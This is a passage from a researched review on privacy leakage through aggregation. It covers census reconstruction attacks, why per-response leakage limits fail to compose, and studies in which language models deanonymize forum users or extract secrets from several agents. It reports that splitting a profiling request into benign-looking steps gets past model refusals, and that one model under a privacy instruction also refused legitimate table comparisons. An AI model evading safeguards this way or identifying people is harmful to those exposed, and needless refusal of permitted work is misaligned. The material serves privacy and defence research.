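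A list can fit the tables without being the true one, so Abowd and colleagues also calculated how much any two fitting solutions could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution fits. For those people, the published tables are equivalent to the confidential swapped records, with age in 38 bands instead of exact years. An outsider can prove this without any confidential data. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of records could differ between solutions.

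The effect of adding tables is especially relevant to filters. An earlier version of the study used 32 of the 34 sets and proved that its reconstruction was exact for 82.9 million people. Adding the other two sets, both counts of people by race, raised that total by 14.3 million. Both sets had passed the Bureau's rules for tables.

These records have no names, so Abowd and colleagues matched them by block, sex and age to two lists of named people. One list came from rather inaccurate commercial data bought around 2010. The other came from the Bureau's own files and was used to simulate an attacker with better information. They then checked whether the race and ethnicity attached to each person were correct.

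They paid particular attention to the 3.4 million people who were the only one of their sex and age band in their block, differed from the block's most common race and ethnicity, and lived in a block with only one possible reconstruction. With the better list, the attack attached a record to 2.4 million of them and got the race and ethnicity right for 2.3 million (95%). The commercial list covered fewer people but had the same success rate, with about 560,000 correct out of 587,000.

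The table compares reconstruction with two ways of guessing from the block's make-up. It gives the percentage of inferences that were correct, using the better list.

| Method | Everyone | Unique people in local minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 77.9 | 95.2 |
| Guess the block's most common race and ethnicity | 76.6 | 2.5 |
| Guess at random in proportion to the block | 66.3 | 20.2 |

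### What the critics dispute

The Bureau cited early versions of these results when it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, a decision that made many users of census data unhappy. Several researchers argued that the attack was much less impressive than it sounded.

Ruggles and Van Riper argued in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that the Bureau had run the equivalent of a clinical trial without a control group. The blogger Jessica goes through their numbers in *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census' motivation for using differential privacy*. They simulated 10,000 blocks and found that a random combination of age and sex matched somebody in the block 52.6% of the time. Assuming everyone had the block's most common race and ethnicity, they expected 40.9% to match on all four details. The Bureau's reconstruction had matched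 46.5%, which is not much better.

Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, reply that this simulation credits the guesser with finding the same person over and over. By its scoring, someone who guesses "50-year-old woman" every time succeeds about 57% of the time, although such women were less than 1% of the population. They are right about the scoring, but Ruggles and Van Riper were also right that the experiment needed a control. The two guessing methods in the table above serve as one, and their results for the population as a whole largely support the critics. With the commercial list, guessing the most common race and ethnicity beat reconstruction, by 45.9% to 41.2%. Reconstruction does better than guessing for people who are unlike their neighbours.

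Francis, who also helped to design Diffix, takes the guessing argument further. In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022), he guesses that each person has the majority race and ethnicity of their block, using only their address and the version of the 2010 data that the Bureau had protected with its new method. His guesses are 75% accurate for 98% of people, while the Bureau's attack reached that accuracy for 85%. They are practically certain for the 11% who live in blocks where everyone has the same race and ethnicity. He concludes that the Bureau was measuring the wrong thing, not that its new method failed. The census exists to show who lives where, and in his view an inference from that information is not a disclosure.

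Both sides accept that distinction. Abowd and colleagues give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents are white. Anyone can guess that a resident is white, and the guess would be just as accurate if she had never filled in the form. For them, a breach occurs when an attacker learns something that could not have been inferred without that person's own record. This is why they concentrate on local minorities. Guessing the majority group is always wrong for these people, so when the attack gets 95% of them right, the information must be coming from their own answers. Francis measures accuracy across everyone, which hides how well the attack does on these minorities.

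Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objects that many different sets of records fit the same tables. One tract in Laramie County, Wyoming, had 13 non-Hispanic black men aged 25 to 29, spread over nine blocks. The tract tables give their exact ages, but the block tables give only the age band. All 308,880 ways to distribute the ages among the men fit the tables. Muralidhar then made ten reconstructions of the tract's 338 men in that age band and matched each reconstruction to names. On average, two reconstructions gave the same name to only 16% of the records, and no record got the same name all ten times.

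However, the 308,880 solutions differ only in how they assign ages within a five-year band. They all have the same number of these men in each block, which is enough for somebody who knows a neighbour's approximate age to look up his race. Jarmin and colleagues add that Muralidhar overstated the number of solutions by leaving out some tables and using seven categories of race where the block tables have 63. Where solutions differ, an attacker can run the reconstruction many times and trust the records that keep coming up, as the blogger Ted explains.

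Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer's main objection is that reconstructing a record does not reveal whose it is. If a block has ten men, all 44, white and non-Hispanic, an attacker can reconstruct it perfectly and still not know which record belongs to which man. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) makes a similar point by giving reconstruction and matching separate success rates, each of which limits the harm. The distinction matters for the headline figure of 97 million, which counts records rather than identified people. Even in the group of 3.4 million, the attack both matched and correctly described only about two thirds.

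But an attacker can sometimes learn private facts about people without telling them apart. Jarmin and colleagues imagine data showing that all ten men of a certain age and ethnicity in one postcode have cancer. All ten would have lost their privacy, even though nobody could tell which record belonged to which man. Output checkers already look for this kind of disclosure, called group disclosure.

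Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer also note that the theorem covers errors added to answers. If an operator alters the records first and answers every question from the altered copy, an attacker can recover only the copy. Dinur and Nissim made the same point, and it holds for the census, where the attack recovered the swapped file. The 2010 swapping was too light to protect the most exposed people. When Abowd and colleagues tried swapping half of all households, 78% of the attack's inferences about the most exposed people were still correct, and most of the statistics became far less accurate.

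The two critics believe that properly applied suppression would have worked too. The 2010 tables used no suppression, so they can't show whether a minimum cell count would have worked. Abowd and colleagues estimate that the primary suppression rules from 1980 would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables used for drawing voting districts, even before secondary suppression.

The harm in the experiment was not severe, because race and ethnicity are not secret for most people. Abowd and colleagues say they chose these attributes as an illustration, and that other census tables could expose whether a child was adopted or a couple was of the same sex, but they did not attempt those reconstructions.

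### Which assumptions hold for a language model

The theorem assumes numerical answers, one fixed dataset behind all of them, and errors that are mostly small. The firm's assistant fits these assumptions well because it reports counts and averages, and last year's medical leave no longer changes. Salaries could be reconstructed too. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues explain that the secret values can be any numbers, and that if every total is accurate to within E, the errors in the reconstructed values add up to at most 4E. Current salaries do change, but an outdated answer can be treated as an answer with an error.

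A short program could send 3,500 questions, more than anyone would type into a chat window, and a stateless filter would treat the last one exactly like the first.

A language model's occasional errors, such as misreading a question or making up a figure, are poor protection because the attack can still work when a quarter of the answers are wildly wrong. If the model gives a different wrong number each time, the attacker can also repeat the question and average the results.

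Forcing the assistant to answer in vague words would protect the records better. If it says that "most" of a group took leave, the count could be anywhere from half the group to all of it. An attacker who reads this as three quarters could be off by a quarter of the group, and with errors that large the theorem doesn't guarantee that the attacker can rebuild the records. This doesn't prove that the records are safe. A manager who has to plan next year's budget would also probably stop using an assistant this vague.

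Building a profile of someone from public text is a different problem because there are no totals to solve for. A model might answer that the person is probably a nurse, seems to live near the coast and has mentioned a teenage son. The reader combines these details to rule out other people, as Sweeney did with the voter list. The source material also changes, because people move house and a later search may turn up different pages.

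The errors also differ, because one mistake can affect many answers. If a model has mistaken a hospital porter for a nurse, it may carry that mistake into its answers about income, training and working hours. Asking more questions will then add detail to the wrong description, much as the census attack recovered the swapped file. No theorem establishes how many such answers it takes to identify somebody, or how inaccurate they must be to prevent it, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

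## When limits on single responses add up to a limit on the whole

Reconstruction theorems cover numerical answers about a fixed dataset. For prose, an operator could try a more general filter that scores each response by how much it reveals about a secret and blocks any response that scores above a small limit. A hundred responses that pass this filter sometimes reveal at most a hundred times the limit, but they can also reveal much more, even when every response scores zero.

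### Two responses that each reveal nothing

The usual score is mutual information, the average number of bits by which seeing a response reduces a reader's uncertainty about the secret. It is written I(S; Y), where S is the secret and Y is the response. If S is whether Ann took medical leave, and a manager thinks yes and no equally likely, the manager's uncertainty is one bit. A response that settles the question carries one bit of information about S, a hint that is right 75% of the time carries about 0.19 bits, and a response about the car park carries none.

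The chain rule gives the total for two responses, Y₁ and Y₂:

I(S; Y₁, Y₂) = I(S; Y₁) + I(S; Y₂ | Y₁)

The last term is what Y₂ adds for a reader who has already seen Y₁. A per-response filter has no record of Y₁, so it can only measure I(S; Y₂), which is what Y₂ reveals on its own. That figure is too high if Y₂ repeats Y₁, but it can also be far too low.

Let S be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let R be the result of a fair coin flip, also 0 or 1. The first response is R. The second is "S xor R", which is 0 if S and R are the same and 1 if they differ. There are four equally likely cases:

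| S | First response (R) | Second response (S xor R) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A reader who sees only R learns nothing about S, because the coin flip is independent of S. A reader who sees only S xor R also learns nothing about S, because each value appears once with S = 0 and once with S = 1. A reader who sees both responses learns S, which is one bit of information, because each pair of responses appears in only one row.

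No score computed on single responses, however well designed, can limit what they reveal together unless the operator knows something about how the responses are related. Each response by itself is a fair coin flip whatever the secret S is, so a filter that blocked it would also have to block coin flips that have nothing to do with S.

The same trick can expose a whole database. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) studies privacy definitions that limit how much a release may change a reader's beliefs about certain secrets, given assumptions about what the reader believed beforehand. The paper describes a system that leaks nothing, by that standard, if used once. In the example, three people are each equally likely to have a yes or a no in their record. Half the time, the system reports whether each of the other two records matches the first. Otherwise it reports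 whether the number of yeses is odd or even.

Suppose one report is that the first and third people have the same record and the second has the opposite. The records must be either "yes, no, yes" or "no, yes, no", and each person is still as likely to be a yes as a no. If another report is that the number of yeses is even, only "yes, no, yes" remains. The system picks the type of report at random, so getting both types and exposing everyone takes three uses on average. Bai and colleagues concede that their examples are pathological. No operator would build this system on purpose, but an operator can't rely on a definition that permits it.

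### What it takes for the limits to add up

In the xor example, R might be a fact about somebody else, such as whether Ben took medical leave. The two responses would then be "Ben took leave" and "Exactly one of Ann and Ben took leave." The second response scores zero only for a reader who has no idea whether Ben took leave. A colleague who knows that he did learns Ann's secret from it. A score that accounted for what this colleague knows would have given the response a full bit.

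The limit therefore has to hold whatever the reader already knows. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) develops a score of this type, called maximal leakage. It is the largest factor by which a response can raise anyone's chance of correctly guessing anything about the data, measured in doublings, or bits. A yes-or-no answer scores at most one bit because it can at most double that chance. Twenty such answers can multiply it by at most 2²⁰, or about a million. Someone who began with a random guess among 330 million Americans would then have at most about a 0.3% chance of identifying whose record it is. But a reader who had already narrowed it down to two people might need just one answer.

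Now suppose R is the result of a coin flip the system uses to disguise its answers. Nobody can predict the flip, so R and S xor R each leak nothing, even by the worst-case score. Together they reveal S because both use the same flip. If the system had flipped a new coin for the second response, the pair would have revealed nothing. The randomness in separate responses must therefore be independent.

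*Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) proves the exact rule. If the first response leaks at most k₁, and the second leaks at most k₂ whatever the first turned out to be, the two together leak at most k₁ + k₂. A per-response limit meets this condition if it holds for any reader and the system draws new noise every time. (New noise does let someone repeat a question and average the answers, but each repetition counts towards the total.)

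*Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Mutual Information Measures* (2020) points out that ordinary mutual information, which assumes one particular starting belief, also adds up if the responses are independent of each other once the secret is fixed. The responses about Ann and Ben don't meet this condition, because both depend on Ben's status even when Ann's is fixed.

A per-response limit restricts the total only if a system that keeps records across responses also caps the number each person gets, counting all of that person's accounts. With a limit of 0.1 bits per response, 283 responses could still add up to the 28.3 bits needed to single out one American.

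Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, is the best-known guarantee whose limits add up. Other guarantees with this property may need similar conditions. Bai and colleagues prove that, in their framework, a system must satisfy conditions of the same form as differential privacy if its limits are to add up and still do so after any further processing of the outputs.

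### Forbidden conclusions instead of forbidden outputs

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, apply this theory to language models. They distinguish attackers who try to make a model produce a particular forbidden output from "inferential adversaries", who want to know something and don't care which outputs they learn it from. An inferential adversary may never need the forbidden output that a filter checks for. In the researchers' experiment, a weaker model gained more forbidden knowledge from a filtered model's acceptable answers than from attempts to provoke a forbidden one.

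Their score, impermissible information leakage, compares how sure a reader is of a forbidden conclusion before and after seeing the responses:

leakage = p(after) × log₂ [p(after) / p(before)]

If a reader's confidence in a conclusion rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 2.85 bits. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, also a ninefold increase, the leakage is only 0.03 bits, because the reader still has little reason to believe the conclusion. To score a system, Glukhov and colleagues add up the leakage for the forbidden conclusions only, then average over the responses the system might give. For Ann's medical leave, an operator would probably forbid both "yes" and "no", since either answer is private, and the score is then ordinary mutual information.

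A "(k, ε)-information censorship mechanism" is a system that keeps the expected leakage from any k questions at or below ε, for every reader in a specified collection of starting beliefs. Checking every combination of k questions is impractical because there are too many. Glukhov and colleagues therefore limit each response and derive the total, building on a version of the Pufferfish definition by Nuradha and Goldfeld (2022), in *Pufferfish Privacy*. If each response leaks at most ε, their theorem gives

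total leakage ≤ kε + dependence between the responses

where the dependence is what the responses reveal about each other once the secret is fixed. In the xor example, k is 2 and ε is 0, so the first term is zero. But with S fixed, each response determines the other. The dependence term is one bit, which accounts for the entire leak. Working it out means looking at the responses together, so a per-response filter can't do it.

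The term disappears if every response depends only on the secret and fresh noise. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that this could hold when there is a single true answer and every response follows from it. That seems unlikely for an assistant with access to personnel records. Its answers to a manager about Ann will also depend on Ben, the rest of the department and how it has interpreted the records, and many responses will share those influences.

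The proof also has a gap when only some conclusions are forbidden. Suppose a reader is already 90% sure of the forbidden conclusion, and each response is an independent hint that is right 60% of the time. The dependence term is zero, but two hints together leak about 5% more than twice what one hint leaks. The theorem holds if the collection of starting beliefs includes every belief that a reader could reach along the way. ε then limits how much each new response leaks to a reader who has seen all the earlier ones.

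### One response in 400

To show that such a system is possible, Glukhov and colleagues describe one that sometimes returns nothing. For each question, it gives the model's response with probability t and otherwise returns a blank. Because chance alone decides, a blank reveals nothing about the secret. The expected leakage falls in proportion to t, so the operator sets

t = ε / (leakage of the worst possible response)

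or t = 1 if the worst response is already within the limit.

Suppose the worst response leaks 2 units and the operator allows a total of 0.5 units over 100 responses. Each response may then leak 0.5 / 100 = 0.005 units on average, so t is 0.005 / 2 = 0.0025, and the system may answer only one question in 400. Someone who asks 100 questions has a 78% chance of getting no answer. Lowering the cap to ten questions raises the chance that each question is answered to one in 40, but a user who asks all ten can still expect only a quarter of an answer in total, because the expected number of answers is the total allowance divided by the worst leak (0.5 / 2).

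Even with 399 responses blanked, the guarantee covers only the average leak. Any response that gets through can still leak its full 2 units, and the blanks do little to protect the person whose diagnosis it reveals.

If blanks don't help honest users at all, the assistant keeps only 1/400 of its usefulness. The operator could exempt harmless questions from the mechanism, but would first have to solve the original problem of recognising them reliably.

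Glukhov and colleagues also prove a bound on usefulness for any system that meets the limit, not just this one. The amount an honest user can learn from a response is at most the sum of

- ε,
- the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain if the user knew the answer to the forbidden one, and
- whatever the response reveals about permitted answers to the forbidden question.

Suppose a filter forbids both answers to the question of whether Ann will be on medical leave. A manager who has to arrange cover for her wants to know exactly that, so the manager can learn at most ε. For another manager, who is planning next year's salary budget, knowing about Ann's leave would settle very little, so the bound allows a useful response but doesn't guarantee that one exists. The bound applies separately to every forbidden question, and the tightest limit comes from the one closest to what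 the user wants to know.

### A system that tracks what readers know

This drawback comes largely from preparing for the worst possible reader at every question. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) reduces it by giving the system a memory. The paper studies classifiers trained on confidential data, where the secret is which records are in the training set. The system adds noise to each prediction before releasing it.

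A reader can choose the second question to exploit the first answer, so setting the noise as if each reader had seen nothing before is not enough. Protecting against every belief a reader might hold works, but according to Zhu and colleagues, the bound on total leakage then either grows with the square of the number of responses or requires excessive noise. After each response, their system calculates what the best-informed reader would now believe and uses this to set the noise for the next response. The total leakage is then at most the sum of the limits for single responses, even if the reader chooses each question based on earlier answers.

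To make this calculation manageable, they create 128 overlapping training sets, with each record in exactly half of them, and train a model on each set. They pick one of the sets at random to be the real one. When nearly all the models agree on a prediction, that prediction reveals little about which set is real, so it needs little noise.

The table gives the highest possible success rate, in per cent, for someone guessing whether a particular record was in the real training set. Before the first response, the rate is 50%.

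| Limit per response | 1 response | 100 responses | 10,000 responses | 1 million responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁸ | 54.4 | 91.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2⁻¹⁶ | 50.3 | 52.8 | 76.9 | 100 |
| 2⁻²⁴ | 50.0 | 50.2 | 51.7 | 67.0 |
| 2⁻³² | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 51.1 |

All four limits look safe or nearly so for a single response, but the first two guarantee nothing after a million responses. The strictest limit still gives a meaningful guarantee, and the system using it correctly classified 87.8% of the images in a standard test. Limits on single responses can therefore add up to a limit on the whole and still leave the system useful, at least when the secret is precisely defined, the output is one label from a short list, and the system remembers what it has released.

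### Measuring leakage in free text

All of these guarantees depend on knowing how much a response could leak in the worst case. An operator can work this out for a label from a short list, but a paragraph has far too many possible versions, and information can hide in its choice of words. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote stories with a secret word in their instructions. The word never appeared in any story, but for many leading models, a second model that read the story could name more than 20% of the secret words within 20 guesses.

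Software that reads text for explicit or implied secrets can miss most of what a model's routine answers reveal. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well personal facts in a model's memory could be inferred from such answers. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, software of this kind scored 0.058, while a model trained to pick up subtler traces scored 0.319. A filter built on the lower-scoring software would have rated many of these answers as safe.

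Testing more examples doesn't establish a worst case. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) shows that if a tester checks 256 of 4,096 records at random and finds no leaks, the tester can be 95% confident only that no more than 46 of the 4,096 leak. Calculating the probability of one particular output doesn't solve the problem, because a guarantee has to cover every prompt somebody might type.

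In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Amiri (2026) estimated mutual information with a neural network, because calculating it directly is intractable, and trained chains of agents to keep the estimate low. In a chain of two agents answering medical questions, the estimate fell from 0.49 to 0.06, and the share of attacks that failed rose from 42% to 81%. This is an improvement, but it does not establish a worst-case limit, because a low estimate from this type of estimator may mean either that there is little leakage or that the network failed to detect it.

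One way to avoid the problem is to control how the system produces text instead of scoring the result. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) limits how much more likely any response can be than it would be from a safe model. This caps the extra information a response can leak, whatever the text contains. The cap is relative to the safe model, so the system can still leak anything that model would.

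*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) extends the method of Zhu and colleagues to text. For each token (a word or part of a word), a public model proposes candidates and 128 privately trained versions vote on them. The system adds noise only where they disagree. With a limit of 2⁻³² per token, someone who reads a million tokens can guess correctly at most 51.1% of the time whether a record was in the training data, the same bound as for the classifier. The system kept 74% of the benefit of training on the private text.

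This shows that a limit for free text is possible, though Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani tested it only on GPT-2-small, a tiny model by current standards. The limit also protects less than it might seem to. They planted a distinctive string in the training data and found that the system still produced it at essentially the same rate, even when readers could not tell whether the real training set had contained it. The guarantee concerns where the text came from, not whether it contains private information, so it would not stop the firm's assistant from revealing Ann's diagnosis.

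### What to protect, and from whom

An operator also has to decide in advance what counts as a secret. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) measures what responses leak about one named property of the data and proves that limits on single responses add up to a limit on the whole. The operator of the firm's assistant could name each person's salary and medical leave. But in the example by Patil and colleagues, the harm came from inferring that John was probably worried about his heart, and few operators would have thought to list that. In *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk*, Rollings and Oard (2025) tested whether software could recognise when releasing one more item would make protected facts easier to infer. They found that current techniques give some protection when the protected facts are identified in advance, but that being good at making such inferences may not mean being good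 at preventing them.

Maximal leakage needs no list of secrets because it covers every possible one, but this means it also counts harmless information toward the limit. An exact count of how many of the 12 staff cycle to work has 13 possible values, so it can add up to log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits, to the total. A count of those who took medical leave has the same maximum, so a manager who asked only about cycling could still reach a low limit.

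Zhu and colleagues' guarantee assumes a reader who has unlimited computing power and knows everything about the system except which training set is real. Real readers, such as a curious colleague, are usually weaker. Even for the strongest reader, the accounting can overstate leakage. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani estimated that the actual leakage was about 17% of the amount their system counted. That ratio comes from one small model and one collection of text, so it is weak evidence for allowing six times as many responses.

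Planning only for readers with realistic beliefs is riskier. Bai and colleagues examine an operator who makes a best guess at what readers believe and adds a range of similar beliefs as a safety margin. They construct a system that stays within its limit for every belief in the range but still reveals the secret after three uses on average. Covering all possible beliefs would prevent this, but the operator would also have to protect against beliefs that nobody holds. If the records concern an infectious disease, for example, one person's illness may affect everybody else's record. Protecting against every such connection would leave almost nothing to publish.

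## How well language models combine scattered personal details

Researchers have tested how well language models can identify people from ordinary remarks. They give the models scattered details about people whose identities they can check, and count how often the models name the right person. In most of this work, a per-response filter would have no clear reason to block any single response.

### From ordinary comments to personal facts

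Identifying a writer often starts with inferring facts the writer never stated. For *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and spent about 112 hours labelling them by hand with attributes such as age, occupation, location and income. GPT-4, the most accurate of the nine models they tested, got 85.5% of the attributes right on its first guess, with accuracy ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. In one example, GPT-4 inferred that a writer lived in Melbourne from a complaint about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", which drivers make mainly in that city.

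Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes places, ages, organisations, dates and other explicit details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high for text that no longer mentions any places. The tool worked best when a comment stated the fact outright. Accuracy fell by 41 points on the attributes that the human labellers had found easiest, but by only 8 on the hardest. A filter that looks for explicit details would have the same weakness.

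### From facts to names

Once a model has quasi-identifiers such as a town, an occupation and an age, the next step is to find the one person they fit. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model with web search could do this unaided. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and gave the model a summary of what remained. The model correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

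Results were more mixed elsewhere. Among 25 academics on Reddit, the model got 13 right and five wrong. Among 36 people who had posted in a career forum, it got only nine right and one wrong, probably because many described their work in general terms without naming employers or projects.

In one test, Lermen and colleagues did not already have the participants' names. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues used the model to try to identify the scientists in 33 of these interviews. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct but could not confirm them. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, identified six participants from the same collection.

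Lermen and colleagues compared language models with an older method by searching about 89,000 Hacker News users for the accounts that matched 987 LinkedIn profiles. One model summarised each person's posts, a similarity search produced a shortlist, and further models chose a candidate and gave the match a confidence rating. The older method, adapted from a 2008 attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, compared lists of attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages, giving more weight to rare ones.

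The table shows recall, the percentage of people correctly matched, at three levels of precision, the percentage of proposed matches that were right.

| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Similarity search alone | 26.3 | 16.1 | 4.4 |
| Search followed by reasoning | 54.2 | 50.0 | 45.1 |

Longer reasoning helps most when mistakes have to be rare. Letting the same model reason for longer raised its recall at 99% precision from 36% to 45%, so newer models will probably do better.

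The older method does well on structured data. When Ko and colleagues gave it eight slightly altered film ratings from one of 1,000 Netflix users, it identified the right user 98% of the time, compared with 99% for GPT-5. With only two ratings, the older method was right 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-5 and 53% for Claude 4.5. The best models therefore have the largest advantage over the older method when the clues are few or contained in prose.

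Another of Lermen and colleagues' experiments comes closest to measuring aggregation itself. They took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films both in the main film forum and in smaller ones, and tried to match the two halves of each user's activity using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, the share they matched depended heavily on how many films a user had mentioned in both places:

| Films in common | Users matched (%) |
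|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 |
| 2–4 | 8.4 |
| 5–9 | 23.2 |
| 10 or more | 48.1 |

A person's opinion of a film is among the most harmless facts about them. A filter that rated each opinion separately would have no basis for treating the tenth differently from the first.

These figures probably overstate the danger to careful people. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page is not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such people are easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. Every person in these matching tests also had a match to find. Suppose a system correctly names half of the people it could identify and wrongly names 1% of everyone else. If only one person in a hundred is identifiable, among 10,000 people it will name 50 correctly and 99 wrongly.

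Lermen and colleagues studied this problem in a different set of Reddit users. They split each user's history into an earlier and a later part, discarded a year of comments in between, and searched for the later parts among 10,000 candidates. When every user had a match, their full method found a third of them at 99% precision, meaning that 99% of the matches it proposed were correct. They estimate that if only one user in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version would still find about 9% of those users at 90% precision.

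### Steps that look like ordinary work

Lermen and colleagues describe their matching method as a combination of "seemingly benign summarization, search and ranking tasks", and doubt that model providers will be able to detect it. A summary of someone's comments looks the same whether the user is thinking of hiring that person or trying to identify an anonymous critic. In later responses, the model picks a match from a shortlist and gives a confidence score.

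When models did refuse, the reason was often the subject matter. One model declined to summarise the comments of 83 Reddit users because the content was inappropriate, not because of what the summaries were for. When Staab and colleagues tested models in 2023, those from Meta and OpenAI refused no requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%, and many of Google's refusals concerned comments on sensitive topics such as domestic violence.

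A filter is most likely to work on the final response, when a model that has identified the person behind an account by itself reports who it is. An operator could block such responses, but the filter would have to distinguish them from the many legitimate responses that name people, such as one that says who wrote a paper. It would also act only after the model had made the identification.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, tested a defence applied to each step separately. They built a system that compiles profiles of people from public sources, then instructed its underlying models to refuse privacy-related tasks. They tested four models on four stages of the work. Three models refused nothing at any stage, and GPT-4o refused 6.9% of the tasks in one stage and none in the others. Garbled output also counted as a refusal, which favoured the defence.

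In the same study, one commercial research tool refused all 30 requests for a full profile. The model behind it declined in only one of 30 cases when given the component tasks. The tool may have had safeguards that the model lacked, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits the other results. The user's purpose is clear from a request for a full profile but not from a request to summarise a web page.

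Models can also link records when nobody has asked them to. Ko and colleagues created pairs of ten-record tables, with one table in each pair anonymised and exactly one person appearing in both. They asked models ordinary questions about the tables, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. Here a single response can state the link, so a filter could catch it if it had information that the two records were supposed to stay separate.

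An instruction to protect privacy worked much better in this experiment than in Chen and colleagues' experiment, probably because each model was given both tables and could infer what linking them would reveal. The instruction cut the three rates to 7%, 5% and 0%, while task scores fell by five to ten points. When users asked for a particular person to be identified, it cut Claude 4.5's identification rate from 98% to 3%, but the model's task score fell from 99% to 45% because it also refused legitimate comparisons of the two tables. GPT-5's task score fell by only five points.

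Lermen and colleagues also suggest that forums could limit how quickly anyone can download users' posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports, and that model providers could monitor for misuse.

### Several agents with part of the data each

Sometimes the facts are not public, and the agents that hold them can refuse to share them. In the example of John and his blood pressure monitor, three agents each gave an outsider a harmless piece of the answer. Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios to test how often this happens and whether the agents can prevent it. In one, a user called Alice wants to know which employees flew to Honolulu at the company's expense. Separate agents hold the flight lists, payment methods, personal details and approvals. She questions them in turn and learns that Jane Smith in marketing flew on a company voucher, and which manager approved it.

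The scenarios also include harmless conclusions that require the same kind of combination, so a defence that refuses everything would score badly. A leak occurs when the asker's final answer matches the secret. The asker was always the model Qwen3-32B, and the researchers gave it a correct plan for which facts to collect. The results are therefore close to the most this asker could extract, though a stronger model might extract more.

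Patil and colleagues tested two main defences, both stateful. In the first, called theory of mind, each agent considers what the asker probably knows already, based on earlier questions, and what the next answer would let the asker infer. In the second, the agents pool their records of questions and answers and vote on each new question, and one vote against blocks it. The researchers compared these defences with simpler arrangements, including one in which a single agent votes several times.

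Each cell gives the percentage of secrets protected, followed by the percentage of harmless tasks that succeeded.

| What the agents use | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own table only | 31 / 69 | 34 / 66 | 71 / 64 |
| Plus a list of harmful combinations | 36 / 76 | 34 / 67 | 76 / 64 |
| Plus the list and past questions | 30 / 64 | 39 / 74 | 92 / 64 |
| Reasoning about the asker | 89 / 57 | 97 / 53 | 94 / 62 |
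| One agent voting several times | 97 / 57 | 93 / 61 | 81 / 66 |
| Agents voting together | 87 / 70 | 90 / 70 | 88 / 66 |

The decisions in the top two rows use no record of earlier questions, so a per-response filter could make them. With Qwen, agents using only their own tables let the asker reach the secret in 69% of sensitive cases and the right answer in 69% of harmless ones. With Gemini, both figures were 66%. These agents showed no sign of distinguishing sensitive tasks from harmless ones, and many of the secrets the asker failed to reach were probably safe only because the asker made a mistake.

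GPT-5 did much better, protecting 71% of secrets with no record. Some questions, such as a request for an employee's payment details, probably look suspicious on their own, and a strong model may detect them. A stateless check can therefore help when one of the pieces is sensitive by itself, but it would not help if every piece were as bland as an opinion of a film.

Memory alone, meaning past questions added to the list of harmful combinations, made little difference for the weaker models. Qwen did slightly worse and Gemini slightly better. For GPT-5, it raised the share of secrets protected from 76% to 92% without affecting harmless tasks, so memory alone was about as good overall as either of the more elaborate defences.

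Reasoning about the asker protected most secrets with all three models, but it lowered the success rate on harmless tasks by 12 points with Qwen and 13 with Gemini, compared with agents using only their own tables. Voting together protected slightly fewer secrets, but harmless tasks succeeded at least as often as in that baseline. Patil and colleagues attribute this to the agents' varied views. That may be part of the explanation, but with Qwen, a single agent voting several times did just as well on the average of the two scores.

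A stricter measure is the share of matched pairs in which agents both protected the secret and allowed the harmless task. Gemini with agents voting together did best, at 62%, compared with 21% for agents using only their own tables.

These scores do not reflect two drawbacks. All the arrangements below the top row relied on the operator to list the harmful combinations in advance. The pooled record also contains the agents' answers, so it brings together facts the organisation had kept separate.

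### Agents that work in a chain

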